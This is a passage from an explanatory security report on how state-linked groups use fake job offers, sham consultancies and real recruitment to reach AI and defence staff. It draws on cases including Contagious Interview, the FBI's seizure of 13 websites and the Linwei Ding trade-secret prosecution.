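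Contractors are exposed in the same way. PurpleBravo is Recorded Future's name for the hackers behind Contagious Interview. Its report *PurpleBravo's Targeting of the IT Software Supply Chain* lists 20 potential victim organisations, some in the AI industry. It warns that the group's heavy targeting of IT and software firms in South Asia also endangers companies that outsource work there. The report does not establish whether the hackers chose the AI companies for their AI or just reached developers who happened to work at them.

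### Hiring as a weak point, and what AI changed

*Threats to the defense industrial base*, published by Google Threat Intelligence Group in February 2026, covers attacks by state-backed groups and criminals and identifies recruitment as one of the main ways into the defence industry. The Hacker News (2026) summarises the study under four themes, one of which is direct approaches to employees and the abuse of hiring by North Korean and Iranian groups. The other three are attacks on makers of battlefield technology for the war in Ukraine, Chinese groups' use of network equipment as a way in, and breaches at manufacturers that supply the industry.

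The Iranian groups have learned from the North Korean ones. A group that Google calls UNC1549 (UNC marks groups it has not yet fully classified) runs its own version of Dream Job against aerospace, aviation and defence companies in the Middle East. Another Iranian group, UNC6446, hid malware in apps for writing a CV or taking a personality test and aimed them at people in the American and Middle Eastern defence industries. These apps also exploit people's wish for a new job, but they don't require a recruiter to keep up a conversation.

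According to a Google study reported by Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek, attackers increasingly reach their targets through hiring processes, personal email and personal devices, often with methods that avoid the usual security systems. Job hunting suits these attackers because most of it happens on accounts and devices that the employer can't scan.

Google also caught UNC2970, a North Korean group it associates with Dream Job, using its AI model Gemini to prepare lures. According to the February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the group used Gemini to gather public information on valuable targets, research major cybersecurity and defence companies, and map technical jobs and their salaries. Salary information helps a fake recruiter make an offer that is tempting but believable. Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved, but acknowledged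 that such research is hard to tell from ordinary professional work.

Other hackers besides UNC2970 have used AI to research their targets. APT42, a group backed by the Iranian government, gave Gemini a target's biography and used it to work out a persona or scenario that would get a reply. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described hackers who asked AI models for detailed charts of who works for whom in finance, internal security and human resources departments. One hacker tried to find out the exact make and model of a target's computer. Such a chart gives an attacker much of what the hackers learned about Binance's wallet staff in June 2026, without infecting anyone's computer.

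The attackers also use AI to make their front companies look real. Silent Push's *Contagious Interview* reports that the three front companies had AI-generated employee profiles, a technique that sham consultancies also use. *Inside Lazarus* (Hutchins, 2026) follows a North Korean group that targets blockchain application developers and may have started out as fraudulent IT workers. Help Net Security's *With AI's help, North Korean hackers stumbled into a near-undetectable attack* reports that the group used ChatGPT and the AI code editor Cursor across its operations.

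Clumsy grammar and a poor sense of local custom used to give many fake messages away, but Google thinks AI can largely remove these signs. AI can also sustain a believable conversation over many messages before any malware arrives. A small team can therefore research more people, write to them in their own languages and hold more conversations at once. The individual attention that Dream Job operators give their targets is becoming practical for a mass campaign like Contagious Interview.

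AI has not changed what happens once a lure succeeds. In Expel's *The AI threat that's actually worth worrying about from Q1 2026*, Hutchins and his colleague Aaron Walton argue that a company is equally exposed whether its attackers wrote their malware in three months or three hours. The damage still depends on access controls, software updates and how well the company monitors its computers. The Binance theft supports this, since the most important failures there involved permissions.

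The public evidence also does not show that AI makes people more likely to accept a fake job. Google reports what hackers asked Gemini to do, and none of the companies compares how often lures succeeded with and without AI. Fake recruiters fooled aerospace employees in 2019 without modern chatbots. In the Indicator case, the hackers paid people in four countries to sit through interviews, which suggests that AI could not do this as convincingly for less money.

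That limit may not last. When Google said in February that it had seen no "breakthrough capabilities" from state-backed hackers, it was describing the last quarter of 2025, and AI models have improved a great deal since. By May, Google had found criminals with a previously unknown software exploit that it believed they had developed with AI.

### Approaches to the people who maintain shared software

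Much of the software that AI companies use comes from open-source projects. Some of the people who maintain these projects are especially valuable targets because they can publish new versions that thousands of companies install. An attacker who infected a maintainer's laptop through a fake job offer could reach all of those companies.

In the large attacks of March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP got into projects including LiteLLM, which connects programs to models from different AI companies, and the security scanner Trivy, and stole cloud keys and other credentials from affected systems. Google Threat Intelligence Group says the attackers got in through compromised software packages and malicious pull requests, which are changes that outsiders propose to a project's code. Google describes no recruiter, interview or other social approach to a maintainer.

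The best-known social approach to a maintainer is older and used an offer of free help rather than a job. In 2024 a software engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that comes with most versions of Linux. A contributor who called himself Jia Tan had spent more than two years doing useful work on the project, until its overworked maintainer trusted him to publish new versions. Nobody has publicly established who he was. His free help is an example of what Burkett calls reciprocation, and it might well work on a maintainer who would be wary of a recruiter.

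The TeamPCP attacks and a lure aimed at a maintainer would affect an AI company in much the same way, by putting malicious code in an update from a trusted project. Training the company's staff to recognise fake recruiters would not stop either, because the attackers never have to contact the staff.

### How analysts decide who is responsible

Analysts usually attribute an attack by comparing its malware code, servers, email addresses, targets and methods with those of earlier attacks. In the 2025 drone attacks, ESET found familiar malware, hidden in open-source programs in a familiar way, and the usual kind of target. It attributed the operation to Lazarus with high confidence. In 2019, it found similarities in targets, tools and the use of fake LinkedIn accounts, but considered them only hints of a link to Lazarus.

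The hackers make mistakes that help researchers track them. In March 2025 Validin, a company that maps internet infrastructure, published an article about Lazarus. Within about a day, people had registered for its free service with email addresses that researchers had already linked to Contagious Interview. Validin blocked the accounts but later left one open to watch what the hackers searched for. Some of the hackers had also left test data in the logs of their own fake assessments, including one who used the name "Lazaro".

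Indicator's case rests partly on an analysis of two wallets by TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency. Hutchins examined the code and called the operation "almost certainly North Korean", and Google found overlaps with a North Korean group it already tracked. These judgements are not fully independent, because Indicator gave Hutchins and Google material from the same investigation. But code and payments are different kinds of evidence, and it would be hard to fake both consistently.

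Analysts can attribute an attack to North Korea more reliably than to a specific North Korean hacking unit. MITRE ATT&CK notes that North Korea forms and reorganises these units as priorities shift, and that they often share people, servers, malware and methods. Help Net Security reports that several groups use the same three pieces of Contagious Interview malware against different targets. Finding that malware on a laptop therefore points to North Korea but does not show which group put it there or what the group wanted.

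The Hacker News (2026) lists nine other names for the activity that Recorded Future calls PurpleBravo, including Famous Chollima, Gwisin Gang and DeceptiveDevelopment. These names are not exact synonyms, because each security company sees different attacks and draws the boundaries differently. For example, Help Net Security describes Famous Chollima as specialists in getting hired under false identities. The overlap may reflect real links, since Recorded Future (2026) found connections between the fake interviewers and North Korea's fraudulent IT workers and is still investigating how far they go. Analysts also disagree about the chain of command. Silent Push says the hackers behind the front companies are part of Lazarus, while the security firm DTEX attributes the interview campaigns to a group that probably grew out of an IT organisation whose place in the North Korean state is still uncertain.

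As in the Binance case, the lure itself is weak evidence of who sent it or why, and the Iranian groups have copied Dream Job. A lab that receives a suspicious coding test should not assume that North Korea sent it or that the sender wants cryptocurrency.

### Why nobody knows the number of victims

The published counts measure different things. Recorded Future's largest figure is 3,136 IP addresses linked to likely targets of Contagious Interview. This is not a count of people, because an office can share one address and one person can use several. Many of these likely targets may never have opened a malicious file. The company also counts 20 organisations as potential rather than confirmed victims.

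The figure of 230 from Milenkoski and colleagues comes closer to a count of people, but it has errors in both directions. It includes some people who only completed a fake assessment and never reached the stage that installs malware. The logs came from just a few servers and covered less than three months, so the researchers think the true number is much higher. The count also depended on the hackers' carelessness, since a team that secured its servers properly would not appear in it.

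The figures for Dream Job are even less complete, since ESET can describe only attacks that its products detect or that a company asks it to investigate. An approach that an employee ignores usually leaves no record. An employee who falls for one may not report it, because that would mean admitting to having looked for another job, and perhaps to having run a stranger's code on a work computer.

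## Fake consultancies that pay for inside information

North Korea's fake recruiters mostly need a candidate to open or run a file. Western governments accuse China of using job adverts to turn people into sources. The employer appears to be a consultancy or think tank that pays for written reports. Recruits put the information the client wants in these reports, so the recruiters don't need malware.

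On 3 June 2026, five security agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, issued a joint warning about this method, *Safeguarding Our Secrets*. The Canadian agency, CSIS, announced the bulletin in *Professional networking sites and online job platforms*, which lists MI5 and the FBI among the partners. The agencies attribute the recruitment to China's military intelligence services, whose officers or affiliates pose as staff of cover companies. These companies are invented or misrepresented to hide who is recruiting, and they claim to be based outside China.

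### Five stages that resemble freelance work

The agencies divide the method into five stages.

| Stage | What the recruiter does | Why it looks ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Advertises for foreign policy or defence analysts on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork, then ranks the CVs by likely access to sensitive information | Genuine firms use the same sites, and every employer ranks CVs |
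| Interview | Talks to the candidate online, if at all, and may ask about government contacts or, with military applicants, their unit, base or ship | Remote interviews are common, and consultancies value people with contacts |
| Trial report | Asks for a sample report on a topic such as China's relations with another country, defence in the Indo-Pacific or trade | Analysts expect a writing test, and public sources are enough to complete it |
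| Further requests | Explains that the client needs more privileged information, and at some point moves the conversation to a "secure" messaging app | Clients want more than they can read in a newspaper, and many people use encrypted apps for work |
| Payment | Pays from a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report, and may offer more for more sensitive material | Freelancers often charge by the piece and use online payment services |

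Fake consultancies carry out the recruitment cycle by message and rely heavily on a trial report written by the target. From the report, the recruiter learns how much the target knows beyond what is public and how they respond to a request.

At the fourth stage, a recruit can recognise the purpose from the request itself. Most of the recruiter's earlier requests are ones a genuine client might make, with exceptions such as asking for the name of a sailor's ship. But the change can be gradual. intelNews' *Probe uncovers network of fake websites enticing Westerners to spy for China* (2026) describes recruiters who first pay well for information from open sources, then offer more for sensitive material and eventually ask for classified material.

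Much of what the recruiters want is not formally secret. CSIS explains that the "non-public" information they press for includes unclassified details of government policy and military capabilities, which an intelligence service can combine with more sensitive reporting. An official who knows that a classified document is off limits may still see no harm in describing which of two policies the department prefers.

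Payment comes last in the agencies' list, but it can reveal the scheme before the questions do, because a recruit may be paid for a harmless first report. The money often comes from the account of someone the recruit has never dealt with, through a service such as PayPal or Western Union, or in cryptocurrency. The size of the fee can also be a clue. The US Army warned its personnel in 2024 about "disproportionate" offers such as $1,000 for a two-page paper, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Now accepting applications* (2026). But consultants' fees vary so much that a high fee is weaker evidence than payment from a stranger's account.

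By the time the recruiter asks for privileged material, refusing is harder, as Burkett's principle of commitment and consistency would predict. The recruit may also be counting on further payments from the client.

### The 13 websites the FBI seized

On 10 June 2026, a week after the bulletin, the FBI seized 13 web addresses belonging to such companies. According to the Justice Department, the operators had been creating the websites since November 2023. They advertised jobs such as "Senior Analyst" and "International Affairs Consultant" on Upwork, Wellfound and several smaller platforms. They openly sought current or former US government and military employees to share their expertise with unnamed clients.

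The operators used aliases, fictitious people, the stolen identities of real people and AI-generated photographs. They also gave recruits contracts and confidentiality agreements to sign. The paperwork made the companies look legitimate, and the confidentiality agreements may also have discouraged recruits from asking anyone else about the work. Other parts of the operation were careless. One site had testimonials from characters in the comedy film *Anchorman*, Lybrand reports in *FBI seizes over a dozen websites*, a CNN story on the FBI's affidavit, the sworn statement behind the seizure.

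The affidavit lists seven recruits without naming them. The recruiters asked for papers on subjects including US-China relations, Iran, and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and pressed for "insider" or "exclusive" information. The payments went through PayPal from foreign bank cards and accounts, according to *FBI Web Domain Seizures Highlight China’s Virtual Espionage Strategy* (2026) from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute that has exposed several networks of this kind. It is unclear whether any of the recruits handed over classified material.

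The FBI found the websites because some of the people the recruiters had approached came forward. Many of them had noticed odd payments, said Dan Wierzbicki, who leads counterintelligence at the bureau's Washington field office, according to AP's *FBI seizes 13 websites that officials say were used by China* (2026). A typical complaint was that a consultancy was paying in cryptocurrency. People who saw nothing strange had no reason to call the FBI, so there were probably more recruits than the seven known.

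The operators denied that any foreign government was involved, and some of them may believe it. The FBI says they acted "wittingly or unwittingly" for the Chinese government, so some could have thought they were running a research business for a private client. The freelancers who conducted interviews for North Korea were in a similar position. In such an arrangement, the people who order and write a report may not know who reads it.

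### New websites after the seizures

The Justice Department announced no arrests, and Lybrand reports that the operators were all overseas. They lost their web addresses but could register new ones. FDD points to a Russian influence operation whose fake news sites were back online within 24 hours after the United States seized them in 2024.

Within a month there were signs that the recruitment was continuing. On 30 June the China specialist Bill Hayton asked on X whether a Singapore-based advisory firm approaching Western security analysts was a Chinese front. FDD looked into the question, and its *Suspicious Firms Still Seek Professionals With Military and Government Experience* (2026) reports that two other supposed advisory firms had almost identical websites and that a fourth site shared some of the same technical features. The fourth site listed the registration number of an unrelated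 London charity, phone numbers reserved for film and television, and "recent" publications dated months in the future. All four sites were built with Lovable, an AI website builder, and their addresses had been registered since March.

FDD acknowledges that this evidence does not concretely tie the four sites to Chinese intelligence. A false charity number proves that someone is lying, but ordinary fraudsters also run fake employers, for instance to collect personal data. The reasons to suspect espionage are the kind of people the firms approached and the resemblance to earlier operations.

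On 23 November 2026, CNN reported more than 100 further suspicious websites. International Business Times' summary of the investigation, *FBI Shut Down 13 Suspected Chinese Spy Websites* (2026), says the targets included journalists, trade consultants, specialists in international affairs, and former officials and soldiers. CNN also interviewed 12 people the recruiters had contacted, according to Kommersant's *шпионы из КНР используют подставные вакансии для доступа к данным в США* (2026). Max Lesser, who leads FDD's research on these schemes, had already told Nextgov/FCW in February about a network of more than 100 sites. The two counts may overlap, and neither shows how many recruiters there are, since one person can run many websites.

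It is even harder to tell how often the sites succeed. FDD (2025) examined an older group of fake consultancies, the Foresight Network, whose three main websites shared an email server and had all been registered in China within about three months. One of them had a chief executive called John Doe. FDD could not establish whether the network had ever made contact with a former official, but argued that its survival for more than three years suggested some return on the investment. This argument is weak, because a website is cheap enough to keep online for years without a single useful recruit.

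Lesser gives a better reason to take crude sites seriously. He told Nextgov/FCW that recruiters need only "the thinnest veil of cover" for a first approach (Government Executive, *Suspected Chinese operation aims to recruit former feds with job postings*, 2025). Once a candidate has replied, a conversation can win more trust than the website. Lesser also pointed to a State Department official who had just received 48 months in prison for passing classified documents to Chinese agents. The official had communicated with two people who said they worked for international consulting firms.

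That case was one of at least five that Nextgov/FCW counted in 2025 in which prosecutors accused current or former US government personnel of passing sensitive information to foreign intelligence services, mainly China's. In nearly all of them, the first contact was online. Only one or two similar cases had become public in each of the previous three years. Recruitment may have increased, especially after about 212,000 people left the federal workforce, but prosecutors may also have become more active. Several of the offences had begun by 2024, before the layoffs, and some as early as 2022.

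### Dickson Yeo and Kevin Mallory

Two older prosecutions show in more detail how the method works, because both ended in convictions.

Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean doctoral student, began working for Chinese intelligence in about 2015. In 2018 he set up a sham consultancy under the name of a well-known American firm and advertised jobs. He received more than 400 CVs, about 90 per cent of them from US military and government personnel with security clearances, and passed on the CVs that might interest his handlers. He also approached people through LinkedIn and paid some of them to write reports, supposedly for clients in Asia. One of the people he paid, an Army officer at the Pentagon, wrote about what an American withdrawal from Afghanistan would mean for China. Yeo pleaded guilty in 2020 to acting as an illegal agent of a foreign power, and a US court sentenced him to 14 months in prison.

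The CVs were valuable even if the applicants never wrote a report. The handlers learned from each one where the applicant worked, what clearance they held and that they were open to a new job. Applicants disclosed this at the first of the five stages, before anyone had asked them an improper question.

Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer, was in debt when a supposed recruiter contacted him on LinkedIn in early 2017. The American Bazaar describes the work he was offered as apparent foreign-policy consulting. The client claimed to work for a Shanghai think tank but was a Chinese intelligence officer. Mallory travelled to Shanghai twice, accepted $25,000 and sent classified documents using a phone his handlers had given him. A jury convicted him in 2018 of conspiring to pass defence secrets to China, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2019.

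Mallory understood the arrangement and wrote to his contact that the other side's object was to gain information and his own was to get paid. His motive in the MICE scheme was plainly money, and a warning about fake consultancies is unlikely to have stopped him. A warning might have helped the people who wrote reports for Yeo, because he hid from them where their work was going. They are closer to the researcher in the invented example.

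### Whether the warning extends to AI researchers

The Five Eyes agencies say the recruiters look for security clearance holders and military personnel, as well as people with only indirect access to government information, such as academics, journalists, freelance writers and think-tank staff. The agencies do not mention AI labs.

AI policy researchers fit the description fairly well. A think tank analyst who advises officials on chip export controls knows things about trade and security policy that the government has not announced. Advance notice of a new export rule could be valuable to a government whose companies need the chips. Recruiters have already asked for information of this kind. In May 2026, as FDD notes, the New York Times reported that a supposed Singaporean business consultant had offered a staff member of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party $10,000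 for information about the committee's activities. A former senior State Department official told Nextgov/FCW that a fake firm had offered payment for an analysis of US plans for Venezuela. The offer came weeks before American forces captured the country's president.

The inference is weaker for technical safety researchers. They may know about a model's unreleased test results, the weaknesses of its safeguards or a lab's plans, but that is mostly commercial and scientific information, and the agencies describe a search for military, political and economic intelligence. The adverts sought foreign policy and defence analysts, and none of the reported topics was AI. A recruiter who commissions a report also needs someone who can judge it, and that person is harder to find for a technical report than for an essay on Iran.

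The FBI said in a statement to Nextgov/FCW, carried by Government Executive, that foreign adversaries are also looking for "experts in business and academia with technical expertise". Fake consultancies imitate work that safety researchers already do. Many write reports for a living, and academics and independent researchers often take paid consulting. A few thousand dollars may mean little to a lab engineer, but it could be a month's income for a doctoral student or someone between grants.

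The closest parallel comes from journalists. After the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published *China Targets*, an investigation into how Beijing pursues its critics abroad, two supposed consultancies contacted its reporters. ICIJ's *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists* describes both approaches. A man who called himself William Harrison, from a Singapore firm, offered $300 per article plus "unlimited bonuses". When he moved the conversation to WhatsApp, his profile showed a Hong Kong number and a Chinese name. A "Gregory Thompson" from New York wanted help with a study of Chinese repression abroad.

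The reporters did not need security clearances to become targets. They had published work that mattered to China and presumably knew more than they had printed, such as who their sources were. A safety researcher who publishes an evaluation of a new model is in much the same position. Strangers can see from the paper what the researcher works on, and the researcher usually knows about failed experiments and conversations with the lab that the paper leaves out.

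Thompson also sent the reporters a link to a document that he wanted them to improve. The link resembled ones that Chinese state-backed hackers had earlier used to steal information while posing as ICIJ journalists. If it was a hacking attempt, as ICIJ suspects, the consulting offer was a way to get into the reporters' files, and whoever made it may never have wanted a report. A researcher who accepts such an offer but plans to reveal nothing could therefore still lose data by opening the client's draft.

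The argument that fake consultancies pose a threat is strong for people who work on AI policy, and plausible but indirect for technical researchers outside the labs. It is weakest for the labs' own engineers, who have the most valuable knowledge but don't much resemble the people in these cases.

Researchers without clearances would also find the scheme harder to recognise. Governments mark classified documents and train people to handle them, so a clearance holder who reaches the fourth stage at least knows that some information must not be shared. An AI researcher usually has to rely on a confidentiality agreement, which may be vague, and a sense of what colleagues would object to.

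The law also protects these researchers less. *Order Unsealing as Specified* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) lists the seizure of the 13 websites under the federal statute on bribing public officials. The Justice Department also alleged identity theft and money laundering, which could apply to any fake consultancy. But paying a private lab's employee for information would not normally count as bribing an official, so prosecutors would probably use trade secret law instead. They would have to show that the information was a trade secret, which is difficult for an idea that fits into a few sentences.

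### What China says and what the evidence supports

China rejects these allegations. Its embassy in Washington called those behind the June seizures "entirely fabricated" and "malicious slander", AP reported. Mishra's *Western Intelligence Agencies Flag Chinese Recruitment Scam Aimed At Sensitive Data* reports that China also called the bulletin's claims false. When Nextgov/FCW asked about the Foresight Network in 2025, an embassy spokesperson claimed not to know the websites and objected to accusations of spying "without factual basis".

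A denial is weak evidence either way, since a government that ran such an operation would be unlikely to admit it. The complaint about evidence deserves more attention, because the Five Eyes agencies described the method without publishing the intelligence behind it. In the seizure case, the public facts are that the operators were overseas, hid the source of the money and wanted reports on subjects that interest Beijing. But many other governments and companies are also interested in relations between China and the United States. The place of registration doesn't settle the question either. The Foresight sites were registered in China, but intelNews reports that others in the network the FBI disrupted were registered in India, Pakistan and Thailand.

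Yeo's guilty plea and Mallory's conviction are much better evidence, because both cases went through a court. They establish that Chinese intelligence has used sham consulting work to recruit people, but not who is behind any particular website in 2026. Some of the hundred or more sites that CNN found may belong to common criminals.

### Why a sham is hard to tell from a genuine client

Expert networks are companies that connect paying clients, often investors, with specialists for an hour's conversation or a short piece of written work. The expert may never learn who the client is. Fees can reach hundreds of dollars an hour, and confidentiality agreements are routine. A researcher who has taken a few such calls is therefore used to several practices that might otherwise make her suspicious of a cover company.

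Looking up the company exposes only the crudest fakes. FDD searched Asian business registers for the firm behind the Foresight website and found nothing, but a similar search would have found Blocknovas, which North Korean hackers registered in New Mexico. It would also have found Horizzen, a real consultancy in Brisbane. One of the 13 seized websites used Horizzen's name, logo and text, and the real company learned something was wrong when people began calling and emailing about jobs it had never advertised. A Singapore address doesn't help tell real from fake either, because many fake consultancies claim one and many honest firms have one.

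A client's reaction to an expert's refusal to share confidential information helps distinguish a cover company from a legitimate expert network. Cover companies offer more money for the same answer, while a well-run network has good reason to accept the refusal, since the answer could expose it and its client to prosecution. Expert networks tightened their rules against sharing confidential information after American insider-trading prosecutions around 2010, in which investors had bought company secrets through such networks.

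This test is also imperfect, because some genuine clients push for secrets. China has the same worry about foreigners. In May 2023, its state security officers raided the offices of Capvision, which runs an expert network there, and state television accused foreign clients of using such consultancies to obtain state secrets.

A researcher on a consulting call can rarely find out who is paying for it, but she can usually tell whether an answer would reveal something a lab has chosen not to publish. Such an answer would harm the lab whether the client was an intelligence service, a competitor or a hedge fund.

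## Engineers approached with invitations, pay and posts: three court cases

Fake consultancies mostly look for people who know about government, but three American prosecutions involved valuable technical knowledge that belonged to a company. In the first, a Chinese intelligence officer had an aircraft engine specialist invited to give a lecture. In the second, a supposed recruiter paid a former Army pilot for aviation material. In the third, a Google engineer copied documents about AI supercomputers while dealing with Chinese start-ups.

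All three cases ended in convictions, so the main facts rest on a trial or a guilty plea. The Google case is the most relevant to AI, but the only one in which nobody has shown that a spy made the offer.

### Xu Yanjun and the lecture in China

Xu Yanjun was a deputy division director in the Jiangsu branch of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. He targeted American aviation companies, recruited their employees to travel to China and asked them for proprietary information, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese government intelligence officer sentenced to 20 years in prison*. His usual pretext was an invitation to speak at a university.

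In March 2017 a university in Nanjing invited an engineer from GE Aviation in Cincinnati to give a talk. The engineer worked with composite materials, which GE uses to make lighter fans for the front of its jet engines. Competitors had not managed to copy the design. He gave the talk a few months later and met Xu, who used a false name and claimed to work for a local association that promotes science. His hosts covered his travel and paid him $3,500.

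Engineers often accept such invitations, and universities often pay their speakers. The lecture also let Xu judge what the engineer knew, start a friendly relationship and see whether the engineer would take money, all of which he needed to do before asking for anything secret.

The FBI, not the engineer, seems to have raised the alarm. By late 2017 its agents had contacted GE Aviation, and the engineer had agreed to keep writing to Xu under their direction. In January 2018 Xu asked for information about system specifications and the design process. With the company's approval, the engineer sent him a two-page document with a label warning against disclosing proprietary information. The label helped the prosecution because Xu kept asking for material after seeing it, so he could hardly claim he thought GE's documents were public.

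In February Xu asked for a directory of the files on the engineer's work computer, which would let him choose what to ask for next. He also proposed meeting in Europe during one of the engineer's business trips. American agents could not arrest Xu in China, but the trip made an arrest possible. Xu travelled to Belgium on 1 April 2018 with cash and photographs of the engineer, and the Belgian police arrested him. Belgium extradited him that October.

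Xu was the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial, according to the Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Chinese Intelligence Officer of Espionage Crimes*. In November 2021, the jury convicted him of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and trade secret theft. Prosecutors asked for 25 years. The judge rejected the defence's argument that the almost five years he had already spent in custody were enough, as NBC10 Boston reported, and sentenced him to 20 years. An appeals court upheld the conviction and sentence. Xu had served about a third of his sentence, including pretrial custody, when the United States released him in a prisoner exchange with China in November 2024.

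The operation depended on modest help from GE Aviation. The company had to let its engineer keep writing to the foreign intelligence service that had cultivated him, and decide which document it could risk sending. In return, it learned what Xu wanted. Prosecutors did not charge the engineer, who testified at the trial. If GE Aviation had simply dismissed him in 2017, it would have ended one contact but left Xu free to approach other specialists.

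The verdict also shows that a recruiter can commit a crime without getting anything useful. Both main charges were for conspiracy and attempt, so prosecutors didn't have to prove that GE had lost its fan technology.

### Shapour Moinian and the technical recruiter

Shapour Moinian served in the US Army, where he flew helicopters, from about 1977 to 2000. He then worked for the Defense Department and several defence contractors. While he was at one of the contractors, someone in China who claimed to work for a technical recruiting company contacted him and offered him consulting work for the Chinese aviation industry.

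In March 2017 Moinian met the supposed recruiter in Hong Kong, agreed to supply material on several types of American aircraft, and accepted between $7,000 and $10,000 in cash. He later admitted that, from that meeting on, he knew the people he was dealing with worked for the Chinese government or under its direction. At home he gathered aviation material, including proprietary information from his employer, and handed it over that September during a stopover at Shanghai airport.

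His contacts paid him for it through his stepdaughter's bank account in South Korea. He told her the money came from consulting work overseas, and she passed it on to him in several transfers. The contacts also gave him a phone and other equipment for communicating with them. He met them again in Bali in March 2018 and in Hong Kong in August 2019, when they gave him about $22,000 in cash. By then he had moved to another defence contractor. The two cash payments totalled roughly $30,000, and the transfers through South Korea came to several thousand more.

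Moinian also lied to the government about these contacts on the SF-86, the questionnaire for people who need a security clearance. He left the relationship out in 2017 and again in March 2020, according to ClearanceJobs' *Former U.S. Army Pilot Turned Paid Agent of China Gets Prison Sentence* (2022). He denied that he had close or continuing contact with foreign nationals and that any had offered him a job. He signed the 2017 form months after taking the cash in Hong Kong.

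He pleaded guilty in June 2022 to acting as an unregistered agent of China and to making the false statements, according to the Department of Justice (2022). In November a judge sentenced him to 20 months in prison. ClearanceJobs suggests the sentence may have been short because of how much he helped investigators after his arrest. This is a reasonable guess, since he had agreed to cooperate, but the court could also have had other reasons.

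Like the former CIA officer Kevin Mallory, Moinian soon knew whom he was working for. The recruiter's cover story gave Moinian an innocent reason to reply to a stranger and fly to Hong Kong, but a warning about fake recruiters would probably not have stopped him after that first trip.

The questionnaires did not stop him either, because they depend on honest answers. They were still useful because a false answer on a signed form is much easier to prove than work for a foreign government, which can be difficult to prove when the government hides behind a recruiting company. AI labs can ask their staff to declare outside work and foreign offers, but these declarations would also depend on honesty. Such a rule mostly helps honest employees, who learn what to report and whom to ask.

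### Linwei Ding and a job offer that was real

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on software that helps the graphics chips in Google's data centres run AI workloads efficiently. His job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents about the machines Google uses to train its models.

According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding started copying confidential material from Google's network to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022 and uploaded more than 1,000 files over the next year. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that the government put the total at 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* refers to more than 2,000 pages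 that contained trade secrets.

The files described Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, and its systems built from graphics chips. They also covered a custom network card and the software that lets the chips communicate and combines thousands of them into one supercomputer. They did not contain model weights, so nobody could have used them to run Gemini. But they could have saved a company building its own training cluster a great deal of trial and error. The advantage would apply to every model the company trained, as with the algorithmic insights that RAND describes. The software designs were probably more useful to a start-up than the chip designs, because making an advanced chip also requires a suitable factory.

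From 13 June 2022, Ding received emails from the chief executive of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a young company developing software to speed up AI training. According to the emails, Rongshu had offered to make him chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus an annual bonus and shares. Ding travelled to China that October, stayed until March 2023 and took part in meetings to raise money for the company. In April 2023 its chief executive introduced him to investors as the chief technology officer.

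By the end of May 2023 Ding had also founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which planned to sell software for managing AI computing clusters. MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, accepted the company, and an affiliate of the programme agreed to invest in return for a 7 per cent stake. Ding sent a Zhisuan group chat a document that cited experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and included the words "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

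Ding did not tell Google about either company. His case differs from the others so far because Rongshu was a real business with a real vacancy. Nobody has shown that Rongshu made the offer to gain access to Google's documents or on behalf of an intelligence service.

It is also unclear whether the offer led to the theft. Ding's first upload came about three weeks before the first email described in the indictment. Rongshu may have been in touch with him earlier, and Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports prosecutors' claim that he began the thefts while the company was trying to recruit him. He may equally have started collecting files because he was thinking of leaving and wanted something to offer. In that case, training staff to recognise false recruiters would not have prevented the theft.

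### How Google found out

According to the indictment, Google restricted sensitive documents to employees who needed them, logged file transfers, limited network access for staff who travelled to China and some other countries, and looked for logins that didn't match an employee's location. Ding still uploaded files for almost a year before anyone at Google noticed.

| Date | What Ding did | What Google knew |
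|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to May 2023 | Uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files | Its systems logged activity, but it did not discover the uploads |
| 24 November 2023 | Presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing as its chief executive | Nothing yet |
| 2 December | Uploaded more files, this time from China and to a second account | It detected the uploads within days |
| 8 December | Told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything | It did not know about the earlier uploads or the companies |
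| 14 December | Booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January | Nothing |
| 26 December | Resigned, with 5 January as his last day | It received the resignation |
| 29 December | Still had access to Google's network | It learned of the Beijing presentation, cut off his access and searched his past activity |

Google interviewed Ding about the 2 December uploads. He gave an innocent explanation and told the investigator that he wasn't planning to leave. Three weeks later, Google learned that he was running a start-up, which made his explanation implausible. It then searched the logs and found the older uploads. Investigators also found from camera footage that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China. The colleague told them that Ding had asked for this.

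On 8 December, Google already had the logs that later exposed the first year of copying. Searching them that day would probably have shown that Ding's statement was false. Instead, he kept his access and, according to the trial evidence, downloaded the stolen files to his own computer after signing the statement, less than two weeks before he resigned. When a company catches an employee moving confidential files, it should therefore check the person's earlier transfers before relying on an explanation. However, Google's security staff may have handled many similar alerts that turned out to be harmless, and a full search each time takes work and intrudes on people who have done nothing wrong.

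Google retrieved Ding's work laptop and phone on 4 January 2024. The FBI searched his home two days later, the day before his flight, and arrested him that March. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* says "the material is still gone", whatever the courts decide about him.

### What the courts decided

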